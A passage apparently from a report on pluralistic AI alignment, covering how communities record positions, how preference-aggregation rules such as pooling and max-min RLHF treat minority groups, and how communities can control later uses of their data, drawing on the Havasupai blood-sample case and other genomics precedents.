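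| Scope | Funeral planning by members, using this assistant. The position does not cover other chapels or what the assistant tells outsiders about the chapel's beliefs. |
| Decision rule | Two-thirds of those present at a members' meeting, after two evenings of discussion. 61 attended: 44 for, 13 against, 4 abstained. |
| Reasons | A funeral prayer should come from the chapel's tradition or from someone who knew the dead person. |
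| Dissent | "The assistant may draft a new prayer if the family asks for one and reads it first." Supporters said that members who live alone may have nobody else to help them. |
| Date | 14 March 2026. Review due by March 2028, or sooner if the developer replaces the model. |
| Who may revise it | A members' meeting, under the same rule. Any ten members can call one. Neither the minister nor the developer can change the text alone. |

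The decision rule matters most to an outsider, because it makes 44 votes out of 61 a decision by the chapel rather than a poll of the 44% of members who came. The rejected options matter too, because "no new prayers" means something different if nobody had suggested that the assistant could offer old ones. A developer also can't give any weight in training to a minority view that nobody wrote down, though how much weight each wording should get is a separate problem.

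A principle still leaves hard cases, such as whether an assistant that changes "he" to "she" in an old prayer has composed a new one. Members could settle these by rating a dozen sample answers after the vote and attaching the results to the record. Individual ratings work well here because everyone is judging against a rule the group has already agreed on.

### Confident speakers

Critics object that discussion rewards people who talk well. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that because deliberation depends on language, it can reinforce existing inequalities of power and narrow the range of views that count. In a chapel discussion, for example, a retired headteacher will probably have more influence than a teenager.

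The Chickasaw forum gives some reassurance. Fourteen of the 15 people who attended throughout said they had spoken as much as they wanted, and the same number said the discussion had changed some of their opinions. Participants who thought the risks outweighed the benefits held that view throughout, so they had not given in to the majority. But the participants were willing to spend ten hours at a forum, and someone who habitually defers to elders may not want to say more.

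A better check is to collect private answers before and after the discussion, as STELA did. Suppose 9 of 15 people privately favour a rule beforehand, 14 raise their hands for it at the end, and 10 tick "yes" on a secret ballot right afterwards. On balance, the discussion persuaded one person. The other four probably raised their hands mainly because of who was watching, so the group should record the vote as 10 to 5.

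Individual ratings avoid this pressure, but whoever writes the candidate answers has similar power. AI tools that gather written opinions would help people who dislike speaking in public, but not those who find writing hard.

### Preferences that the question creates

Another objection to surveys is that people may have no opinion until someone asks for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for signs of this in two preference datasets. In one, an annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety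 systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. That is a large effect, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so filtering for consistency could favour strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering would improve a reward model.

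Outsiders' questions can also distort the answers. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and found that 38 lacked feedback from participants at the design stage. It also cites British health surveys in which one agency found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%, a gap that did not appear for the majority population. Community members should therefore help write the questions. The Samiksha project, described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), similarly has communities and experts work out together how to judge health chatbots' answers.

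Deliberation creates preferences too. Few members of a chapel will have had a view on AI-written prayers before the meeting. This need not count against the result, since people often make up their minds by listening to each other. The problem is answers that people give only to finish a form and would not stand by a month later.

A developer can test for that with little effort by offering "no opinion" as an answer and repeating a few questions in different words some weeks later. It should also ask people what they mean by words such as "respectful", because two members can each answer consistently while meaning different things. If the answers keep changing, the developer should record that the community has no position yet, and shouldn't train a model to state one.

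## Turning group positions into a training target

A developer has to turn the positions communities have recorded into something a model can learn from. Genomics offers little help here because it mostly describes groups. A geneticist who finds a variant in 70% of one population and 10% of another can publish both figures. A model that serves two groups with different positions has to answer users from both, so somebody must decide whether it gives everyone the same answer, varies its answers, or treats the groups differently.

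### Two groups and two answers

Suppose a user tells an assistant that their mother has died. Answer A offers sympathy and practical help, and answer B offers the same plus a prayer. A developer asks 1,000 raters which answer is better. Of the 800 raters in group X, 70% prefer A, compared with 10% of the 200 raters in group Y.

The table compares four rules by *agreement*, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the answer the model gives.

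| Rule | What the model does | Agreement in X | Agreement in Y | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all raters | Gives A | 70% | 10% | 58% |
| Weight the groups equally | Gives B | 30% | 90% | 42% |
| Maximise agreement in the worse-off group | Gives each answer half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Make separate versions | Gives A to X and B to Y | 70% | 90% | 74% |

*Pooling* counts each rater once. A gets 560 votes from X and 20 from Y, or 58% of the total, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of ln(0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.32. The rule assumes that fairness means giving every rater an equal say, and therefore that the developer recruited the right number from each group.

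Training can turn this modest lead into a near-certain preference for A. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength β, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.32/β). With β = 0.1, a typical value, a model that initially gave the two answers equally often would give A about 96% of the time after training.

*Equal weighting* averages the two groups' percentages, which gives A (70% + 10%)/2 = 40%, so B wins. Each rater in Y counts four times as much as a rater in X. Groups count equally whatever their size, much as states do in the US Senate.

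*Maximising the worse-off group's agreement* allows the model to vary its answer. If it gives A with probability p, then

agreement in X = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

agreement in Y = 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.8p

Giving A more often helps X and hurts Y, so the lower of the two groups' figures is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.5. The rule assumes that no gain for the better-served group can make up for a loss to the worse-served one.

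*Separate versions* for each group produce the most agreement. They assume that a fair system may treat people differently, and that the system can tell who belongs to which group.

None of the four rules accounts for how much people care. Suppose getting their preferred answer is worth one unit of benefit to each person in X and five to each person in Y. Answer A then produces 560 + 100 = 660 units and B produces 240 + 900 = 1,140. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines *distortion* as the ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the actual average benefit. A pooled model that always gives A would have a distortion of about 1.7.

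### Weighting the groups

In the example, A wins only if group X carries more than two-thirds of the weight. A developer might reduce X's weight to match Y's, which just corrects lopsided recruitment if each group makes up half of the population. But if X is 80% of the population, equal weights give a minority extra power, and that needs a separate justification.

The result also depends on who draws the boundaries between groups. If X counted as three groups with the same opinions, the average would be (3 × 70% + 10%)/4 = 55%, and A would win again.

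In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested weighting as a correction for recruitment. They used 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset with rater demographics. For a "hard panel", they drew 145 raters by lot, with quotas on seven traits such as age, religion and education to match American adults, and trained only on their 5,737 comparisons. A "soft panel" kept all the raters but weighted each by their chance of being drawn for a panel. If X and Y were each half of the population, a panel of 100 would need 50 from each. A rater in X would have a 1 in 16 chance of being drawn and a rater in Y a 1 in 4 chance, which gives the same four-to-one weighting as before.

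They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained models on all the raters unweighted, and on PRISM's US-representative subset of 230 raters. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions about the 75 principles from Huang and colleagues' survey of Americans, and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. At the largest size, the hard panel's model beat the unweighted one 62% of the time and the US subset's model 58% of the time. The soft panel's model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes.

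The difference between the two panels is puzzling. Sana and colleagues prove that soft weighting has the same training objective as the average of all the hard panels the lottery could produce, so if representativeness explained most of the gain, the two should do about equally well. But they trained on only one hard panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The model trained on it also saw each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset, although the ranking didn't change when they retrained it for fewer steps. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, so a British Protestant, for example, could fill an American quota for Protestants without sharing American Protestants' views.

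### Max-min training

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the idea of protecting the worse-off group into a training method:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat until the groups settle. A developer that already knows which community each rater belongs to can skip the sorting.
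2. Find the group whose reward model currently gives the main model's answers the lowest average score.
3. Adjust the main model to raise that score, then check again which group is lowest.

Their experiments show that pooling can serve a minority badly. With two equally large groups of simulated raters, a pooled reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly. When the other group was twice as large, this fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. On the same data, a 7-billion-parameter model with max-min training beat the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With pooled training at ten to one, the win rates were 55% and 45%. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results.

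In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Those preferences are compatible, but no single answer to a bereaved user can satisfy both a group that wants a prayer included and a group that wants it left out.

When groups want incompatible things, max-min can greatly reduce agreement in one group to raise it slightly in another. Suppose Y preferred B by only 51% to 49%. The rule would still have the model give each answer half the time, so agreement would drop from 70% to 50% in X and rise only from 49% to 50% in Y. The same would happen if Y had only two hundred members in a population of millions, because the rule ignores group size.

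Choosing between answers at random is sometimes reasonable. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that fairness may count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question. But randomizing is a poor way to handle secrets. If answer A described a closed ceremony of group Y's, a model that gave A half the time would soon disclose it.

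Max-min also has a technical problem, because comparisons determine only the gaps between a reward model's scores. Suppose X's reward model gives A 0.85 and B 0, while Y's gives A 0 and B 2.2. Ignoring the training penalty, max-min has the model give A about 72% of the time, which makes the groups' average scores equal. If ten points are added to both of Y's scores, the gap between them is unchanged, but X always has the lower score, so the model should always give A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards is sure to avoid this problem. A developer that uses max-min therefore has to choose a common zero point, such as the score of the original model's answer, and that choice affects which group counts as worse off.

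A compromise is to mix the two goals. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) does this with the model's errors. In terms of agreement, its formula would be

(1 − d) × average agreement + d × agreement in the worse-off group

where the developer sets d between 0 and 1. In the X and Y example, with the average taken over all raters, the model should always give A if d is below one-sixth and alternate evenly if d is above it. A small change in a technical setting could therefore decide whether group Y's view counts at all.

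Max-min training also takes a lot of compute and can be unstable, as *MPO* (2025) points out, because it needs several reward models and has to balance competing goals. It may not even serve the worst-off group best. In the experiments in *APPA* (2026), always targeting the lowest-scoring group gave fairly even results, but adaptively combining the groups' rewards served the worst-off group better.

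### Separate versions for separate communities

A developer can avoid much of the conflict by steering the model towards one community at a time. The simplest way is to put the community's written position in the model's instructions. A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested separate reward models with 60 simulated raters in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. Accuracy rose from 46.9% with pooled preferences to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 points. They blame the poor pooled result on majority dominance, but their three groups were the same size, with 20 raters each, so the experiment is weak evidence about minorities.

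Small communities may not have enough raters to train their own reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a method that learns a few basic reward functions from a large pool of raters, then describes each person as a weighted mixture of them. Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights. But the method will still misrepresent a community whose values don't resemble any mixture of the existing functions.

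*Modular Pluralism* (2024) represents communities with separate small models that plug into a large one. Its three modes match the three forms of pluralistic alignment. The large model can summarise comments from all the small models, choose the comment that best fits a requested perspective, or produce an answer based on each comment and average the resulting probabilities. If the last mode reproduced the two groups' preferences and weighted them by size, it would give A 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58% of the time. Its answers would then match members' preferences about 53% of the time in X and 44% in Y, so the minority would still be served worse even though the model accurately reflected the population.

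In a test with American survey questions, the modules raised ChatGPT's accuracy at matching a specified group's most common answer from 53.1% to 56.4%, a modest gain. The six modules were trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media, so no community had approved their output. The design would still suit approved positions well, because a developer can add a module for a missing community without retraining the large model, and can remove group Y's module if the group leaves.

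Each separate version needs a way to decide who gets it. If the system misclassifies one in five users from Y as members of X, agreement in Y falls from 90% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. Guessing people's religion or ethnicity from their messages would also be profiling. It is better to let users choose a version and switch freely, which also helps the 10% of Y who prefer A. Where a community runs its own assistant, as the invented chapel does, the setting already determines which version people get.

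Keeping separate versions also respects what a community has decided. If group Y adopted B at a meeting, pooling would treat that decision as 200 individual opinions and let X outvote them.

### What changes when the raters change

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measured how much a model changes when a different social group supplies the feedback. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants.

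The differences were consistent but small. Models trained on women's feedback scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about 5 points higher for models trained on feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and from White participants than from Black participants. GPT-4o-mini gave these scores. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but Black users might not find the models trained on Black participants' feedback any less emotionally aware.

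Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement on toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Training a model on "women's feedback" therefore still means averaging the judgments of women who disagree with each other.

Ali and colleagues found that how they handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect than the choice of group. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 24 points, compared with 16 for training on the majority rating for each answer and 4 for training only on unanimous ratings. The amount of data could explain part of the difference, since few answers had unanimous ratings. But averaging the ratings leaves one rating per answer, just as a majority vote does, and it reduced toxicity by 23 points. Majority voting seems to discard useful information about how divided people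 are.

Developers can keep that information if the dataset includes several people's answers to the same prompt, as part of Community Alignment does. Pan, Yu and colleagues use such answers in *FGD-Align* to train models towards nearly even odds between responses where raters are split. This would make a model less sure of A in the X and Y example, but it wouldn't show that the disagreement is between two groups.

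### Choosing the rule

With more than two answers, even people who agree that everyone should count equally can disagree about the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and the Borda count, instant runoff and a method called ranked pairs each pick a different winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it always follows one person's ranking, so a developer has to choose among imperfect rules.

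Some rules also reward dishonesty. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) points this out for pooled training, which works like a Borda count. In the earlier example of three ranked answers, the 60% of raters whose favourite lost could have made it win by falsely ranking the winner last. The winner's average against its rivals would have dropped from 70% to 40%, below their favourite's 60%. A community that discusses its answers beforehand could easily coordinate this, though scattered raters are unlikely to.

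If nobody chooses a rule for combining preferences, the choice may fall to the model. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) examined three language models that made joint recommendations for groups of people with conflicting tastes. When the instructions didn't specify a rule or left the choice to the model, the outcomes varied between models.

Freedman's system makes the rule explicit by having a jury of personal reward models vote on candidate answers, using instant runoff in the main version. Instant runoff keeps near-copies of an answer from splitting its support, which matters because language models often write several similar answers. In tests with simulated raters from different centuries, changing the jury or the voting rule could change the outcome substantially. The communities and the developer should therefore agree on a rule before anyone knows which answer it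 favours, and record it with their positions.

### When majorities contradict each other

Voting on principles instead of answers creates a different problem. Suppose three elders agree that an assistant may describe a ceremony to outsiders if, and only if, the ceremony is already public and describing it would do no harm. They vote as follows:

| | Is it already public? | Is describing it harmless? | May the assistant describe it? |
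|---|---|---|---|
| Elder 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elder 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Elder 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each elder is consistent, but the majority's three verdicts contradict the rule that all the elders accept. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that it affects any procedure that shares certain features with majority voting.

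The elders could vote only on the two premises and derive the conclusion from the results, or vote only on the conclusion. Voting on premises can produce a decision that nobody wants. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think the loss is bearable. But each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the plan, even though the votes on the premises support it.

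The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes other solutions. A group can take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers limit later ones, or it can leave some questions undecided. For restricted knowledge, a direct vote on disclosure should probably take priority over the votes on premises, because nobody can take a disclosure back.

This matters for any constitution assembled from separate votes, such as the one in Huang and colleagues' project. All three of the elders' majority verdicts could enter the text. A model that uses the text to label training data would then have to leave one of them unapplied, and no voter would have chosen which one.

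Even principles that don't contradict each other need a method for combining them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes comparing several methods, such as having a language model judge the text as a whole, taking a majority vote among the principles, or following the highest-priority principle that applies. If the methods give different answers to a question, the text doesn't settle it. A community could run this test on 50 sample questions before approving its principles, then use its next meeting to discuss the questions that got different answers.

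### Limits on what a community may ask of a model

Even a perfectly fair count leaves out people who had no vote. Suppose group Y is a church, and 90% of its members want their assistant to say that a rival congregation steals from its collection plate. That claim would harm the rival's members, none of whom were raters.

Members can need protection too. If a woman's husband beats her, a church council might want the assistant to send her to the minister and never mention the police. Even with ninety per cent support, the council can't waive her right to know where to get help. Asking an assistant to offer a prayer, or to keep quiet about a closed ceremony, is different because it puts nobody in danger.

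Such cases are the best argument for a *shared floor*, a short list of rules that apply to every version of a model and that no community can override. The list might forbid false accusations and incitement against outsiders, and require the model to give emergency information and to answer honestly when a member asks how to leave. These rules protect people who did not take part in the vote or who lost it. Communities would benefit too, because the rules would limit what group X's version can output about group Y. With a common list, the developer also would not have to judge each community's morals separately.

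The worry is that the developer would both write and interpret the list. Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that alignment already concentrates power in companies because they decide what counts as "harmful" and "helpful". They add that participants in well-known projects could give their views but had no power over the final model. After Huang and colleagues' project, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. A developer with this much discretion could overrule a tribe's silence about a ceremony by calling it "withholding information", or a church's teaching on marriage by treating it as harmful.

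The floor should therefore cover dangerous acts and leave out opinions the developer dislikes. A church that allows only men to preach disadvantages its women, but a model that omitted this teaching would misreport the church's position. The model can state the teaching and add that some members disagree, if the church's record includes their dissent.

The developer, a community's leaders and the government should not set the floor alone. The developer has commercial interests, and the leaders would be judging their own conduct. A government can enforce the law, but some minorities need protection from their government. It would be more defensible for the developer and several communities to agree on a short list before any data collection, and to send disputes to a panel that the developer can't appoint or dismiss. In an emergency the developer could act first, but it would have to give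 the community written reasons and a quick hearing.

When a developer overrules a community, the model should stop representing that community on the subject. If the developer substitutes its own position and keeps the community's name on the result, users will mistake the company's view for the community's. The developer also should not use the floor to demand data, because a rule about what a model may do does not give anyone a right to preferences that a community has refused to share.

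## Controlling later uses of the data

When a community approves a project, it usually has one use of its data in mind. The data can outlast that use and pass to people the community has never met. A well-known example from genetics is the dispute between Arizona State University (ASU) and the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people whose village lies at the bottom of the Grand Canyon.

### The Havasupai case

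*Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) reconstructs the events, mainly from an investigation that the tribe and the university commissioned together. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an ASU anthropologist, for help with diabetes, which affected about half of the Havasupai. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow. She told him she also wanted to study schizophrenia, and he replied that the tribe would not be interested. The plan they gave the university covered only diabetes, with nutrition classes, blood tests and a search for gene variants linked to the disease. Martin described the same plan to the tribal council, and the team began drawing blood in June 1990.

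In the first year, more than 100 people signed a form that gave the purpose as "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The psychiatrist who collected the samples recalled telling people the study was about diabetes, though he also mentioned schizophrenia and depression as similarly complicated diseases. His successor noticed that people were wary of signing anything. From 1991 to 1994 he took only oral consent and said the research was about diabetes alone. Over 200 people gave blood in total.

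The team found no link between the gene variant it tested and the tribe's diabetes. The first Havasupai project that ASU's ethics board approved was a study of schizophrenia, and by then the team had been drawing blood for a whole summer. Markow let other researchers use the samples, and some received them with identifying information attached. The blood contributed to 23 papers and dissertations, 15 of which dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or migration.

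The tribe found out in 2003, when Martin invited Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student at ASU, to hear a doctoral student present his dissertation. She asked whether he had permission to use the blood to study migration. He said he had assumed Markow had obtained it. The tribal council then banned ASU's staff from the reservation.

In PLOS's *HeLa, the Havasupai, and Informed Consent* (2013), the science writer Ricki Lewis explains why these topics upset the Havasupai. They feared that research on schizophrenia would stigmatize them. To them, the statistical term "inbreeding coefficient" implied sex between blood relatives, which is taboo. Research that traced their ancestors across the Bering Strait contradicted their belief that they had always lived in the canyon.

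In 2004 members of the tribe and the tribe itself filed separate lawsuits. A federal court dismissed the members' claim about informed consent. It held that they had known they were having blood drawn, and that even a fraudulent statement about the purpose would not cancel their consent to the blood draw. A state trial court then ruled against the plaintiffs because they had not complied with Arizona's law on giving notice of a claim (Johnsen, 2008, *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents*). The appeals court revived the suits, and the parties settled in April 2010.

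The university's governing board paid $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). That averages about $17,000 each. The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) also jointly announced a formal apology, the return of the blood, and plans to work together on health and education. According to the newspaper report reproduced in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010), the university had already spent $1.7 million fighting the lawsuits, and 151 samples were left in its freezer.

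The settlement set no legal precedent (Embryo Project Encyclopedia). Mello and Wolf (2010) observe in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the settlement left open what kind of consent is enough for later, unrelated studies.

### The researcher's side and the disputed form

Markow has always defended her work. "I was doing good science," she told the New York Times, adding that progress in genetics often comes from studies with no obvious bearing on a particular disease. She argued that the consent form allowed her to study any disease or behavioural problem. She also maintained that the project had covered both schizophrenia and diabetes from the start, and that participants had signed forms from 1991 to 1994 which must have gone missing when she moved to another university. In her view, the university settled to avoid the cost of further litigation, and the settlement was not a judgment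 on the researchers.

Lewis read the one-page form, spoke to Markow and came to suspect that the press had made Markow a scapegoat. According to a critical reply on the blog Anthropomics (2013), Lewis also said that Markow had not studied schizophrenia. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 1991 grant application in which Markow proposed to study the genetic causes of schizophrenia among the Havasupai. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* also notes that Lewis does not seem to have quoted any member of the tribe.

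The consent form is the best evidence on Markow's side. In Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, Kelly Lowenberg agrees that the form's language would permit the later studies, but regards a signed form as evidence of what people agreed to, not as the whole agreement. Even her reading of the language seems too generous, because although schizophrenia is a behavioural disorder, migration isn't a disorder. People who gave only oral consent, for diabetes research, never agreed to the form's wording.

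A phrase like "to improve our products" in a rater's contract would cause the same trouble. Lowenberg suggests offering people a choice, for example between any research, diabetes research only, and nothing beyond the current study. The New York Times quoted a worry that researchers might then need "some massive database of people's wishes". This objection is weak for preference data, because every comparison is already a row in a database and adding a column for the rater's choice takes almost no work. A community could set the broadest use it will accept for answers that carry its name, and each rater could then choose a narrower one.

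A clearly worded consent form is not enough by itself, though. Kabata (2024), in *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, compares the Havasupai case with that of the Nuu-chah-nulth in British Columbia. In 1985 a researcher there collected 833 vials of blood for a study of arthritis. The leaders and every participant signed consent forms for that study. The researcher found no genetic link, took the blood with him to Utah and later to Oxford, and let others use it for research on viruses and ancestry. The Nuu-chah-nulth learned of this in 2000 from a published article. They had the samples returned to British Columbia in 2004 and set up their own research ethics committee. Their consent forms were much clearer than the Havasupai's, but one scientist had the blood and nobody checked what he did with it.

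### When permission gets old

Even an honest custodian has to decide how long a permission lasts. Ikhane, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *When does broad consent expire?*, put this question to people in Ibadan, Nigeria, where researchers began collecting samples for the HapMap in 2001. The donors gave broad consent to future genetic research. Scientists can now turn such samples into stem cells that can grow into almost any tissue, which nobody knew how to do when the donors agreed.

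Between November 2023 and May 2024, the team spoke to 31 people: six members of the community advisory board, 20 other community members in two focus groups, and five bioethicists. Most thought the old consent still had some validity but wanted researchers to come back from time to time. They disagreed about how often. One focus group wanted renewal every five years "as technology is changing". One of its members suggested a limit of about 20 years, while a member of the board thought the consent would last "50, 100 years".

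Ikhane and colleagues turned these answers into four states of consent:

| State of the consent | Time since it was given | How new the use is | What researchers have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed valid | Up to 5 years | In line with the original consent | Go through normal ethics review |
| Needs reaffirming | 5 to 20 years | In line with it or moderately new | Ask the advisory board or the community, report publicly, and contact donors where possible |
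| Needs new authorization | Over 20 years, or the board or community has not held together | In line with it or moderately new | Get permission from the board or its successor, and disclose that they can't ask the donors |
| Needs new consent | Any | Transformative, such as making eggs or sperm | Run a new consent process for that purpose |

By their own account, the stem cell research belongs in the last row, and the advisory board's agreement can't replace new consent. But the donors were anonymous, so nobody can ask them for it. Researchers may have to recruit new donors or give up the research.

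Several of the authors took part in the original HapMap consultation. They acknowledge that this may have made people reluctant to tell them the old consent was no longer good enough, so they treat requests for renewal as a conservative measure of what people think. The bioethicists were also close to the project. Four of the five had helped enroll participants at the site, and one ran the repository that stores the samples. Everyone was also answering a hypothetical question, and neither the board nor the community has yet reviewed the four states. The study is good evidence that people in Ibadan don't regard broad consent as permanent, but the figures of 5 and 20 years are only a starting point, as Ikhane and colleagues say.

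Five years is too long for preference data, because a developer may go through several models in that time. The table also omits the case that will come up most often, a moderately new use within the first few years. Requiring reaffirmation for such a use would be safer. A permission could then lapse on a fixed date or when the developer proposes something new, whichever comes first. The invented chapel's record already works this way, since its review is due by March 2028 or when the developer replaces the model.

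Renewal also has to cover more than it does in genetics, because a congregation can change its mind. The developer should ask members whether they still hold the recorded position, as well as whether it may keep using their answers. If nobody replies, it should treat the permission as expired, because silence may only mean that people have lost track. Even a member of the Ibadan board that receives reports on how scientists use the samples admitted, "We have forgotten about it since it was many years back."

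The Ibadan case is also a reason to keep raters' contact details. The developer can remove them from the training data and give them to someone the community trusts.

### Letting the community hold the data

A renewal date is of little use if only the party that wants to keep using the data can enforce it. Regulators often won't enforce it. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that US rules on human research don't cover samples separated from identifying information, even though a group label left on a collection can lead to stigma. Codes of ethics don't always help either. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that some guidelines for research with Indigenous communities were vague about reuse and suggested only broad consent to "future research".

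The Australian National University had more than 7,000 samples that researchers had collected from about 40 Indigenous communities between the 1960s and the 1990s. A panel of leading Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians recommended putting a body with an Indigenous majority in charge of the collection. The university's National Centre for Indigenous Genomics has been that custodian since 2016, according to *Indigenous Australian genomes show deep structure and rich novel variation* (Silcocks, Farlow and colleagues, 2023). Its staff tell communities that the collection exists, promote its use in research, and make sure researchers have both personal consent and the community's involvement.

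This has not stopped research. During recent visits, 159 people from four regions gave new blood or saliva samples under modern consent rules, and Silcocks and colleagues published an analysis of their genomes. The study relied on these people, who could be asked for consent, rather than on the old samples the university had held for decades.

In a *tribal data repository*, a tribe or an organisation answerable to tribes stores the data itself and decides on each request to use it. One example is the Native BioData Consortium in South Dakota, which is led by Indigenous scientists. Both arrangements put Indigenous data sovereignty into practice, which *Indigenous Data Sovereignty in Genomics and Human Genetics* (Halmai, Taitingfong and colleagues, 2025) describes as the right of Indigenous Peoples to control data about their communities and lands.

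The best-known summary of what that right requires is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote them for Indigenous data, but they translate fairly easily into questions about any community's preferences:

- *Collective benefit*: will members get a model that serves them better, or will only the developer gain?
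- *Authority to control*: can the community refuse a new use, or does it merely hear about it?
- *Responsibility*: who reports to the community on what the data have trained, and how often?
- *Ethics*: has the community judged the possible harms by its own standards, including harms from uses that may come later?

The principles don't settle who decides on the community's behalf, and nobody can be sued for ignoring them. A community that wants to enforce them needs a contract or possession of the data, preferably both.

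### Six later uses of preference data

Three tools are available. An *access committee* considers each request and releases data only for the uses it approves. A *licence* sets conditions that recipients accept. A *renewal date* ends the permission unless the community extends it. They work very differently for the six most likely secondary uses:

| Later use | Access committee | Licence | Renewal date | What open release gives up |
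|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Works if each model needs a new request | Works if it names the model | Works well, since models change often | Any say over which models learn from the data |
| Putting the model in a new product | Works only if the developer has to report the change | Works if it lists the permitted products | Weak, since a product can launch between dates | The ability to limit the data to, say, funeral planning |
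| Selling the data or the company | Can refuse a sale of the data, but may not hear of a takeover | Works if it ends when ownership changes | Limits how long a buyer can use the data | Any chance to choose who holds the data |
| Training a classifier of group opinion | Can refuse an openly stated request | Can forbid it, but breaches are hard to detect | Weak, since one training run is enough | Protection from campaigners and fraudsters |
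| Imitating the group | Can refuse it | Works best, since the imitation is often public | Useful, since views go out of date | Control over who speaks in the group's name |
| Training on the model's outputs | Doesn't help, since nobody needs the original data | Works only if it also binds the model's users | Doesn't help | Nothing more, if the model is already public |

The classifier is the hardest to police because the developer may already have one, if it has trained a reward model only on the chapel's choices. The agreement should therefore treat the reward model like the data, with the same ban on selling it or passing it on.

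To explain the last row, suppose a company asks the chapel's assistant 10,000 questions and trains its own model on the answers. The company would get much of what the chapel decided without asking anyone for the chapel's data. Only terms that apply to everyone who uses the assistant could forbid this, and the chapel would still have to notice any violation.

Licences also become less reliable as copies multiply. Suppose 20 companies each hold a copy, and each has a 2% chance per year of leaking it or passing it on. The chance that at least one does so within five years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With two companies it is about 18%. The custodian can reduce the risk further by keeping the only copy and letting approved developers train models on the custodian's computers, so that they take away the trained models without the raw answers.

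A chapel of 140 adults can't run a committee and a server by itself. Several chapels could share both, as long as each keeps the right to refuse uses of its own data. At least one committee member should understand what a reward model is. The committee should also have a deadline for its decisions, because without one developers will stop asking for permission.

### Te Hiku Media's licence

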